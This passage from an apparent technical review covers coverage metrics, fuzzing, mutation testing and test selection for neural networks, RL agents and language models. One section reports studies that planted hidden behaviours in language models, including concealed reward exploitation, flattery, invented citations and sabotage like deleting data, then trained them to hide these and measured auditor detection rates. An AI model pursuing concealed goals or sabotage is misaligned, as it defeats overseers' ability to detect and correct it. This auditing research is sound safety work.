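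The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of variables. A driving scene with 12 variables, each divided into 10 ranges, has a trillion cells. Tools such as MDPFuzz therefore estimate how unusual a sequence of states is and use this estimate to guide their search.

### Covering inputs, requirements and learned features

Testers can also measure coverage without looking at neurons, by listing the conditions a system should handle. Suppose the sign classifier has to recognise 10 types of sign in 5 kinds of weather and 4 levels of light. That makes 200 combinations. If 200 tests are too many, 50 carefully chosen ones can include every pair of conditions, such as every sign in fog and every sign at night. These tests would find a failure caused by fog and a particular sign, but might miss one that also requires darkness.

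Coverage of this kind is easy to interpret. If no test includes fog, the developers know what is missing and can add it, but they learn almost nothing from the fact that neuron 2,317 stayed below 0.5. The same list of conditions also works for different classifiers, since it doesn't depend on their internals. Its main weakness is that it covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. A list of weather and light levels, for example, wouldn't lead a tester to try a sign with a sticker on it.

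For the shop's assistant, the natural list of requirements is the refund policy. If the policy has 12 rules, the tester can check that each rule has at least one conversation that depends on it, and then add conversations where two rules interact, such as a sale item that arrives damaged. When the assistant uses tools, the tester can also record which actions and sequences of actions the tests have produced, including cases where a payment fails after the assistant has promised a refund. For a driving policy, the requirements might include giving way at a junction and stopping for a pedestrian.

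Learned features are a compromise between hand-written lists and individual neurons. Surprise coverage, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, compares the pattern of outputs that a test input produces in one layer with the patterns for the training data. An input with an unfamiliar pattern gets a high surprise score. The tester divides the range of scores into sections and counts how many the tests reach, so a good test set should include both familiar and surprising inputs.

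Chen and colleagues found that one version of surprise coverage correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial inputs for five of the nine combinations of dataset and network. This was better than any neuron-based criterion. However, the result depended on the highest surprise score the tester chose to include. When the researchers lowered this limit, one correlation for handwritten digits fell from 0.91 to 0.08, and one for small colour photographs from 0.71 to −0.86. They found no guidance on how to set the limit for a new model.

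Another approach measures how varied a set of images is by using features from a separate, already trained network, so it doesn't need access to the model under test. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan et al., 2023) compared three such measures with neuron-based criteria on four datasets and five models. The best of the three was considerably better than the neuron-based criteria at identifying test sets that revealed many faults, and it was faster to calculate. The result concerns image classifiers, for which good general-purpose features are available. With text, a feature extractor could treat a sentence and its negation as near-copies, as the similarity scores used in metamorphic testing can.

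## Automated search for failures

Fuzzing creates new tests, whereas a coverage score describes existing ones. A fuzzer is a program that repeatedly generates or alters inputs, runs the system on them, and uses the results to choose the next inputs. Fuzzers have exposed many serious bugs in conventional software, where a crash is a clear sign of failure. A classifier or language model usually returns a normal-looking output even when it is wrong, so the tester also needs a way to decide whether the output is correct.

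### The fuzzing loop

Most fuzzers follow the same steps:

1. Start with a pool of inputs, called seeds.
2. Choose a seed and alter it.
3. Run the system on the altered input.
4. Apply the oracle, and save the input if the system failed.
5. Collect feedback, such as whether the run produced behaviour that no earlier run had produced.
6. Add the altered input to the pool if the feedback is good, and discard it otherwise. Return to step 2.

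| | Traffic-sign classifier | Language model answering customers | Driving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Labelled photographs | Questions or whole conversations | Starting scenes |
| Alteration | Add noise or blur | Reword a message or change what a tool returns | Move a car or change the weather |
| Run | One prediction | One reply, or a conversation with tool use | One episode |
| Verdict | The label is wrong | The refund breaks the shop's policy | The car collides |
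| Feedback | New neuron outputs | A new sequence of tool calls | New states, or a lower reward |

Because the fuzzer keeps some of the altered inputs, small changes can build up. Suppose a sign classifier fails only on photographs that are both dark and blurred, and a random alteration has a 1 per cent chance of producing each property. A tester who restarts from the original photograph every time will produce both about once in 10,000 tests. A fuzzer that keeps the first dark photograph and continues from it needs about 100 tests to produce the darkness and another 100 to add the blur. If its feedback doesn't register darkness as new, it discards that photograph and loses the advantage.

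*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) applied this loop to neural networks. The tool adds random noise to images, and deletes, inserts or replaces random characters in text. For feedback, it records the outputs of chosen neurons and finds the most similar outputs recorded so far. If the distance between the two exceeds a limit, the tool adds the input to the pool.

One experiment tested the fuzzer on a digit classifier trained with a deliberately unsafe calculation that gave an undefined result for rare inputs. The fuzzer triggered the error in all ten runs, while random search never did in ten runs of 100,000 samples. Another experiment compared a classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but for 70 per cent of the images tried, the fuzzer found an altered version on which they disagreed. Random search, given the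 same number of alterations to try, found none.

They also fuzzed a small language model trained on Shakespeare, trying to make it produce ten banned words. In 24 hours the fuzzer got it to produce six, and random search got it to produce one.

These results support the loop but are weaker evidence for its coverage measure. As in Ren and colleagues' comparison, the fuzzer could alter inputs it had already altered, while the random search appears to have altered only the starting inputs.

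### Using a fitness score as the guide

Coverage feedback favours tests that produce new behaviour, whether or not they bring the system closer to failing. Search-based testing instead uses a fitness score that estimates how close each test came to a failure. For a driving policy, the score might be the smallest gap between the car and any other vehicle. If three scenes leave gaps of 12, 5 and 2 metres, the search continues from the third, even if the others produced more unusual states.

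Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built STARLA, a tool that uses a genetic algorithm to improve a population of episodes over many generations. STARLA starts with episodes from random starting states, then combines and alters those with the best scores. To combine two episodes, it finds a similar state in each and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. To alter an episode, it changes one randomly chosen step.

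The search tries to minimise three scores for each episode e:

- f₁(e) = the total reward
- f₂(e) = 1 − the predicted probability of a failure
- f₃(e) = the average, over all steps, of the probability of the chosen action minus that of the next most likely action

Reward alone can be a poor guide to failures, because a car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and earn more reward. The second score comes from a separate model trained to recognise episodes that end in failure. The third score identifies episodes in which the policy's choice was uncertain. If the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.52 and "right" 0.48, the gap is only 0.04, and a slight change in the situation could reverse the choice.

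STARLA makes prediction manageable by grouping states in which the policy estimates similar future rewards for each action. Suppose the estimates for two actions are 7.2 and 3.4 in one state, and 7.8 and 3.9 in another. If the tester divides the estimates into ranges one unit wide, both states fall into the same group. The prediction model's input then records only which groups an episode visited, not their order.

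STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing in the same number of episodes, both on Mountain Car and on a task in which a cart balances a pole. That comparison doesn't count the time the search takes. The method also assumes a fixed list of actions, so it would need changes for a policy that outputs a steering angle.

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, searched for dangerous situations in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their program tried sequences of actions until one completed the level, returning to an earlier state whenever the character died. The states it returned to and then escaped from are dangerous but survivable, so the researchers had trained policies play 40 steps from each one. A policy with two possible moves failed about 10 per cent of these tests, while the one with the most moves failed about 38 per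 cent.

They also used a genetic algorithm to create varied sequences of play. Its fitness score combined reward with the number of newly visited states, so a tester doesn't have to choose between reward and coverage.

### Invalid test inputs

An altered input is invalid if no system could handle it or if it no longer belongs to the task. For example, a fuzzer might add noise until nobody can read a road sign, or start a car two metres from a wall at 100 kilometres an hour. The resulting failures don't measure the quality of the system. A search for failures can produce more invalid inputs than random testing does, because impossible inputs fail every time and therefore get good fitness scores.

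Testers can ask people whether generated images are valid. In 2023 Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella had human judges and automatic validators assess images from several test generators. The validators accepted most of the images, but some images no longer matched their expected labels, and the validators didn't always agree with people. A generated digit can look natural and still cause a false alarm if the alterations have turned a 4 into a 9.

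People can't easily judge whether a car could have avoided a crash. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy completed the task from the same starting conditions. This shows that the task was possible, but it also discards real failures that the two policies share. The second policies were strong, failing on none of the random cases in two environments and on 2.5 per cent in the third.

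Researchers can disagree about which inputs are valid. Kang and colleagues avoided starting Mountain Car at the bottom of the valley with no speed because they considered that start invalid. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, considered a nearly identical start to be the hardest valid case and confirmed that an agent could solve it.

### Five fuzzers and random testing

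Kang and colleagues compared five methods with random testing, giving each 12 hours per run and repeating every experiment five times. They used three environments of increasing complexity. In MountainCar, the car has 200 steps to reach the top of the hill. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground for 300 steps without falling. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a car has 200 steps to reach its destination without a collision. Failing any of these tasks counted as a crash.

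The methods choose their tests in different ways:

- MDPFuzz, in the version tested, favours starting states where a small change has a large effect on the reward.
- CureFuzz favours unfamiliar states and those likely to lead to a crash.
- G-Model trains a generative model to produce unusual starting states.
- SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones.
- QDFuzz looks for failures that differ in behaviour.

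*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CureFuzz, a fuzzer designed to measure the novelty of states with little computation. One network, T, has fixed random weights, and another, P, is trained to copy T's output on every state the fuzzer encounters. The novelty of a state s is the copying error, ‖T(s) − P(s)‖², which is high for unfamiliar states because P has been trained on few similar ones.

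The table gives the average results per run:

| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker tests | BipedalWalker crashes | CARLA tests | CARLA crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 |
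| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |

The number of crashes a method finds depends on how many tests it runs and how often they fail. On BipedalWalker, 5.6 per cent of QDFuzz's tests produced a crash, compared with 1.8 per cent for random testing, but random testing found more crashes because it ran over three times as many tests. SeqDivFuzz ran one-sixtieth as many tests as random testing, and only 1.3 per cent of them produced a crash.

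The CARLA driving simulator takes up most of the testing time, so every method ran about 2,000 tests and good guidance mattered more. MDPFuzz crashed the car in 15 per cent of its tests, against 7 per cent for random testing. But its number of crashes varied between runs with a standard deviation of 55 per cent of the average, so five runs are too few to establish the size of its lead.

CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run, the same as its number of starting seeds, which suggests that it stops using a seed after one crash. Kang and colleagues report that in the two simpler environments, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran out of seeds well before the 12 hours were over, so their crash totals partly reflect a design choice that testers could change.

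### Many crashes or many kinds of crash

Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if either the starting state or the trajectory differed at all. Thousands of such crashes might share one cause. They therefore also sorted each method's crashes into groups, once by starting conditions and once by the agent's behaviour:

| Method | BipedalWalker: groups by start | By behaviour | CARLA: groups by start | By behaviour |
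|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

They conclude that there is a trade-off between the number of crashes and their diversity. The CARLA results support this, since MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of behaviour. The BipedalWalker results are mixed. SeqDivFuzz had the most varied starting conditions there, but its crashes fell into only two groups by behaviour, compared with 13 for MDPFuzz. (Kang and colleagues' text describes SeqDivFuzz's score of 8 as diversity of behaviour, but their table lists it under starting conditions.)

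The starting states that led to crashes also differed almost entirely between methods. For this reason, Kang and colleagues recommend combining fuzzers, for example MDPFuzz for speed and QDFuzz for variety. However, a BipedalWalker starting state is a set of 15 numbers, and two fuzzers will rarely generate the same set even if they expose the same weakness. Low overlap is therefore only modest evidence that the methods find different faults.

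Retraining gives a better idea of how useful the crashes are. Kang and colleagues trained the BipedalWalker policy further on crashes from each method, then fuzzed it again with all six. Only retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, reduced the number that every method could find, by between 2 and 79.5 per cent. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes reduced the number that QDFuzz could find by 41.5 per cent, but MDPFuzz then found 30.7 per cent more than before. A developer who checks a repair only with the fuzzer that found the original crashes could easily miss such an increase.

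In an earlier study, He and colleagues reported that retraining on the crashes CureFuzz found reduced later faults by 73 per cent. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, CureFuzz found 804 crashes both before and after retraining. The two teams tested different sets of systems, which may explain part of the difference in results.

### Why MDPFuzz lost its coverage guidance

The original MDPFuzz, published in 2022, guided its search with a statistical model of how unusual each sequence of states was. Mazouni and colleagues repeated its experiments in 2024. According to Kang and colleagues, Mazouni's team found that simpler rules often detected more crashes, and more efficiently, which is why the 2026 comparison used an updated version. MDPFuzz's success in that comparison is therefore not evidence for coverage.

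Lin and colleagues summarise the same replication more favourably, describing the coverage model as effective but slow. In their own work on Humanoid, a simulated robot with 47 starting values, the model needed about 553 seconds to analyse one test. Preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched the model off for that task.

### Random testing as a baseline

Lin and colleagues measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 runs. They chose well-trained agents that failed in fewer than 0.5 per cent of random tests. If an agent fails with probability p, random testing needs 1/p tests on average to find a failure. The Cart Pole agent failed in 226 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 442 tests on average, which is close to the observed average of 492.

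| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QDFuzz | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Priority random testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

Random testing beat all four established methods on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. On Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward of 500, so a search guided by reward can't distinguish runs that nearly failed from easy successes. On Mountain Car, low-reward successes surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found a failure about 23 times sooner than random testing.

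The last row shows Lin and colleagues' own method. A person first states which starting conditions they expect to be hardest, such as a high initial speed. The program tries those early while spreading its tests evenly over the remaining possibilities. The method did best on three of the four tasks, though its lead over CureFuzz and QDFuzz on Humanoid was not statistically significant. On Mountain Car, the failures lay slightly to one side of the position the person had predicted.

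Many studies of new fuzzers don't compare them with random testing, even though it is simple to run and often hard to outperform. The right comparison depends on what limits the tester. If simulation takes little compute, each method should get the same amount of time, including the time it spends choosing tests. If every run uses a real robot, the number of runs matters more than the time.

### Language models and their agents

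A fuzzer for a language model can alter the wording of a prompt, earlier messages in the conversation, or the results a tool returns. Another language model often writes the alterations, which makes them more natural than random character changes. For the shop's assistant, a fuzzer might start with an ordinary refund request, then add a second order, a change of address and a payment error.

A failure might be a false answer, a broken rule or an unsafe action. Some fuzzers look for prompts that lead a model to ignore its safeguards, and others look for ordinary security bugs in an agent's code. Developers also fuzz the libraries and compilers that run these models. The oracle is fairly simple in that case, because a failure shows up as a crash or as clearly different numbers from two versions of the program.

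Prompts are easy to generate, so the bottleneck is usually judging the responses reliably. Suppose a fuzzer produces 100,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a real failure. A language model acting as judge catches 90 of those but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the acceptable conversations. Only about 4 per cent of the 2,088 reported failures are then real. On 200 ordinary test questions, the same judge would raise only about four false alarms, which a person could check quickly.

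Feedback can make this worse. If the fuzzer keeps low-scoring conversations and alters them further, its pool fills with inputs that the judge scores wrongly as well as inputs that the assistant handles badly. Testers can have a person or a second judge check the reported failures, but the second judge should not also guide the search, or the fuzzer will start to exploit that judge's errors too.

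For agents that use tools, the oracle can again check the shop's records. A short program that looks for a refund larger than the purchase, or for two refunds on one order, works well in a fuzzing loop because it is fast and deterministic. It can't detect a refund that the assistant promised but never issued unless the tester also has a way to recognise the promise in the text.

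## Testing the tests by planting faults

A program that checks the shop's records for wrong refunds may miss some. A tester could alter the refund tool so that it sometimes pays a customer twice, then run the usual tests and see whether the program catches it. Mutation testing does this systematically. Unlike a fuzzer, which alters the inputs, a mutation tool alters the system. It plants many small faults, one at a time, and counts how many the tests detect.

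### The mutation score

Suppose one line of the sales-tax function adds 0 to the price of a book, and another multiplies the price of any other product by 1.2. Two tests check that a lamp priced at 100 comes to 120 and that a book priced at 10 stays at 10. A mutation tool makes copies of the function and changes one thing in each. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and the rules for making the changes are called mutation operators.

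| Change | Lamp at 100 | Book at 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 1.2 instead of multiplying | 83.33 | 10 | Killed |
| Swap the rules for books and other products | 100 | 12 | Killed |
| Return 120 for everything except books | 120 | 10 | Survives |
| Subtract 0 from a book's price instead of adding 0 | 120 | 10 | Survives |

A test kills a mutant if it detects the change. No test can kill the last mutant, because subtracting 0 has the same effect as adding it. Testers call such a mutant equivalent. The mutation score, as *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) defines it, leaves equivalent mutants out:

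score = killed mutants / non-equivalent mutants = 2 / 3 = 67 per cent.

A third test, with a lamp priced at 50, kills the remaining mutant and raises the mutation score to 100 per cent. Line coverage was already 100 per cent, since the first two tests ran every line.

Real bugs are often more complicated than these changes. Mutation testing therefore relies on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests that detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones. There is good evidence for this in ordinary software. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite studies of Java projects and of production code at Google in which tests that killed mutants also tended to detect real bugs.

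### Five paired trainings

The tests for a sign classifier are a set of labelled photographs. A tester can plant a fault in three places. They can corrupt the training data, for example by mislabelling some stop signs. They can change the training program, perhaps by setting the wrong learning rate. Or they can alter the trained weights, for example by forcing a neuron's output to zero. Faults in the data or the program take effect only when the developer retrains the classifier.

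Training is partly random, so two classifiers trained by the same correct program will disagree on some photographs. One photograph that the original gets right and the mutant gets wrong therefore proves little. The tester has to train both versions several times and compare the results statistically. Here are invented accuracies for five pairs, where both trainings in a pair use the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices):

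| Seed | Original | Mutant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 91.2% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 91.6% | 91.1% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 92.4% | 91.3% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 92.0% | 90.9% | 1.1 |

The average difference is 0.8 percentage points. If the fault had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs, and only one gives an average as high as 0.8. The probability of getting this result by chance is therefore 1/32, or about 0.031. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the mutant counts as killed.

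If the mutant had reached 92.0 per cent with seed 4, that difference would be −0.1, and two of the 32 assignments would give an average at least as high as the observed one. The probability would rise to 0.063, and the mutant would survive because of a single run. The test also ignores the size of the effect, so five differences of 0.01 would kill the mutant just as five differences of 1 would.

### DeepMutation and DeepCrime

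DeepMutation, published in 2018, was among the first tools to adapt mutation testing to neural networks. It planted faults in the training data, the training program and the trained model, for example by duplicating training examples, removing layers and shuffling weights. It averaged results over several versions of a model to reduce the effect of randomness. Its successor, DeepMutation++, kept only the operators that alter a trained model's weights and structure.

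DeepCrime (2021) starts from real faults collected from Stack Overflow posts, GitHub issues and interviews with experts. It derives 35 operators from them and implements 24, all of which act before training. It counts a mutant as killed only if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and the effect size is at least 0.5. The effect size is the difference between the average accuracies divided by their typical spread between runs. In the example above it is about 3.

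A good mutation score should fall when a tester weakens the test set. Ahmed and colleagues report that DeepCrime's score fell more than DeepMutation++'s. However, total accuracy can stay the same while individual errors change, as with prompt formats.

### Do mutants behave like real faults?

Ahmed and colleagues looked at individual test inputs instead. They collected 86 real faults in classification systems, 19 in the training data and 67 in the training program, each with a corrected version. They used DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ to make mutants of each corrected version. They trained the corrected version, the faulty version and each DeepCrime mutant five times, and applied the DeepMutation++ operators to the five trained models of the corrected version.

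For each test input t, they calculated K(t), the share of the five runs in which the original was right and the altered model wrong. With M for the mutant and F for the real fault, they defined two measures:

coupling = Σ min(K_M(t), K_F(t)) / Σ K_M(t)

overlap = Σ min(K_M(t), K_F(t)) / Σ max(K_M(t), K_F(t)).

Suppose three photographs have K values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for the mutant, and 0.8, 0.2 and 1 for the real fault. The minimums add up to 0.8 and the mutant's values add up to 1.0, so coupling is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. The maximums add up to 2.2, so overlap is 0.8 / 2.2, or about 0.36. Most of what exposes the mutant also exposes the real fault, but the third photograph exposes only the real fault.

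Mutants planted before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64. Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for this group, which slightly favours it, but the differences were also significant in tests that didn't depend on ties. For most operators that act before training, median coupling was above 0.5, but median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. For operators that alter trained models, overlap stayed below 0.20. Both groups were worst at imitating faults in the training data, such as missing values and duplicates.

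Coupling can also be high for reasons unrelated to realism. If a real fault is so severe that the classifier fails on every photograph, every mutant has a coupling of 1. Retraining can also raise coupling, because it changes some borderline predictions even when no fault is present. Real faults and mutants planted before training both involve retraining, but mutants made from finished models don't, so this shared source of errors may explain part of the advantage of mutants planted before training. Comparing the real faults with correct models retrained under new seeds would show how much it explains.

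### Reinforcement-learning agents

For a reinforcement-learning agent, a test is an environment to run in, and the result is a reward. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) defines 11 mutation operators, drawing on catalogues of real faults and earlier mutation tools. Some corrupt what the agent receives during training, for example by adding noise to the reward. Others imitate coding errors, such as failing to record that an episode has ended, and others change the policy network.

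The experiments used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and three training algorithms, with 20 agents trained for each combination of task, algorithm and mutant. Results varied a great deal even without a planted fault. One algorithm's agents earned an average reward of 414 on the pole task, with a standard deviation of 143.

Tambon and colleagues compared three definitions of a killed mutant:

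| Definition | Mutants killed, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| In at least 80% of pairs, the mutant earns less than 90% of the healthy agent's reward | 44 |
| The two groups' rewards differ significantly, by DeepCrime's rule | 49 |
| The two groups differ from each other significantly more than healthy agents differ among themselves | 57 |

The same agents in the same environments give a score of 65, 72 or 84 per cent, depending on the definition. A higher score doesn't mean a better definition, because one that counted every mutant as killed would score 100. The last definition also draws repeated samples of 10 from the same 20 agents, so the samples aren't independent and a standard significance test can overstate the evidence. Applying each definition to two groups of healthy agents would show how often it reports a fault where there is none.

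They then varied conditions such as gravity and the mass of the pole to create more test environments. With the reward comparison, six of the mutants, including one with the wrong loss function, were detected in every environment, so they could not help distinguish good tests from poor ones. Others were detected only in some environments. For example, a change to the spacecraft policy's activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output) was detected in low gravity but not in high gravity, which gives a tester a specific reason to include low-gravity landings.

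### Transformers and the cost of retraining

Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*. Their 52 operators imitate documented faults, many of them specific to transformers, such as letting a model see the later words it is supposed to predict. They planted the faults while fine-tuning seven models, which means training existing models further on a new task. They used five seeds and the same sign test as the example above.

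Jahan and colleagues' tests killed 81.7 per cent of mutants of models such as BERT, which classified texts, and 55.1 per cent of mutants of models such as GPT-2, which predicted the next word. The tasks and the measures of performance also differed, so the gap doesn't show that the second kind of model is harder to test. They wanted labelled examples of faults to train a diagnostic tool, so they discarded the mutants that survived, whereas a tester trying to improve a test set would study those first.

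The work took 54,850 fine-tuning runs and about 27,000 hours of GPU time, or half an hour per run. None of the models had more than 125 million parameters. The full method is impractical for the largest language models. If one training run occupied a developer's computers for three months, training five copies of each of 24 mutants would take 30 years.

Testers can also plant faults by altering a trained model's weights, which avoids training each faulty model separately. Ahmed and colleagues cite estimates that this is 60 to 150 times faster than planting faults before training, but their own results suggest that the faulty models it produces are less realistic. It also requires access to the weights.

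A tester without that access can still plant faults in a model's replies to test whatever grades them. *Mubric* (2026) uses this idea to write better criteria for grading language models, using 201 operators derived from defects in real responses. Many of these operators leave something out or break the logic. For the shop, a tester could take a correct reply about refunds, delete the condition that the item must be unworn, and check that the judge lowers the score. This needs no retraining, but it tests the judge, not the questions the tester puts to the assistant.

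### Language models with hidden flaws

Fine-tuning can also plant a flaw in a large model with much less computation than full training. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it, and three succeeded. A team can do this exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore turned to automated auditors, which are language-model agents that prompt the model under test. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

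Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger collection. Starting from a 70-billion-parameter model, they planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and then trained the model not to disclose it, using one of two methods. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as successful if any of the auditor's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

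The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target model to continue. How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered as much. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

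Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two without that training. A researcher who didn't know which was which spent up to two hours examining reports and transcripts from an automated auditor, and classified all five correctly. Random guessing would get all five right only 3 per cent of the time, but five models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

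The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts obscured it. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result doesn't show that the audit would catch a model that hides.

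These exercises share the central idea of mutation testing: researchers plant known flaws and count how often auditors find them. But an auditor chooses new questions based on earlier answers, whereas a mutation score measures a fixed set of tests. The auditor must also identify the flaw, not just show that accuracy has dropped.

The original model is also a less reliable baseline. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove quirks their model already had, so an auditor could report a real problem and still be marked wrong. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a US intelligence research programme. The programme planted trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger activates, in image, language and reinforcement-learning models. Some models had also learned misleading shortcuts from their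 data, which gave them similar weaknesses that nobody had planted. The programme also found that detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took considerable effort.

The largest difference is realism. Ahmed and colleagues could compare mutants with 86 faults that developers had made by accident. The auditing studies have no comparable set of hidden flaws that arose in ordinary training, so a success rate of 58 per cent on planted behaviours can't be used to estimate the chance of finding a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect their models may be easier targets, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal workings.

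## Choosing what to label and estimating how often a system fails

Planting flaws shows whether testers would notice a problem, but not how often a system fails in ordinary use. To measure the failure rate, testers have to run the system on realistic inputs and judge the outputs, and each judgement costs money. Suppose the shop has records of 10,000 conversations with its assistant and can pay experts to check 200. It could choose the 200 that look most likely to contain a mistake, or a representative sample of 200.

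*Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers by Hu, Guo and colleagues, treats finding failures and estimating performance as separate goals. The best subset for finding failures is the one on which the system does worst, while the best for estimating performance is the one on which its accuracy is closest to its accuracy on the whole set. If 2 per cent of 10,000 conversations contain a mistake and 200 are chosen for labelling, a perfect search would choose 200 with mistakes, and a perfectly representative sample would include four.

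### Scores for ranking unlabelled inputs

Test selection usually starts with a score that the tester can calculate without a label. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and DeepGini measures how evenly it spreads them:

DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the probability of label i. This is the chance that two labels drawn at random with these probabilities would differ. Three other scores use the same probabilities. Confidence is the highest one, margin is the gap between the highest two, and entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

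| Probabilities | DeepGini | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1 − (0.81 + 0.01 + 0) = 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 1 − (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625) = 0.655 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.08 |

All four scores rank the second input first for labelling. With only two labels, the scores always rank inputs in the same order, because each depends only on the higher probability.

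Surprise adequacy, the score behind surprise coverage, instead measures how unusual an input looks inside the network. Let z be the outputs of one layer for the input, and c the label the network predicts. There are three common versions:

- Likelihood-based (LSA) is −log f(z), where f is the estimated density of the layer's outputs for training examples of class c. It is high where such examples are rare.
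- Distance-based (DSA) is the distance from z to the nearest training example of class c, divided by the distance to the nearest example of any other class. If a photograph labelled "stop" lies 6 units from the nearest stop sign and 3 from the nearest speed limit sign, its DSA is 2.
- Mahalanobis (MDSA) measures the distance from the average of class c, scaled by how much that class normally varies.

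Scores based on probabilities can't find errors the model is confident about. In *FAST*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to expose such errors by ignoring internal features that contribute little to correct predictions, then recalculating the probabilities. They reported modestly better rankings than ordinary uncertainty scores give.

### Ranking inputs for image and text classifiers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, compared their new ranking method, DuFP, with 22 others. They tested the methods on four image classifiers and two text classifiers, each with ordinary, corrupted and adversarial inputs, for a total of 18 settings.

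They measured how early each method placed the misclassified inputs, using the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). With N inputs and M failures at positions T₁ to T_M in the ranking,

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + … + T_M) / (N × M) + 1 / (2N).

If 2 of 10 inputs are failures, ranking those two first gives 0.90, ranking them last gives 0.10, and a random order averages 0.50. The table shows some of the results as percentages. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and AGNews contains news articles.

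| Method | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, adversarial | AGNews, ordinary | AGNews, adversarial | Average rank, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 67.0 | 69.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 13.6 |
| K-multisection coverage | 49.7 | 27.5 | 49.5 | 47.2 | 18.6 |
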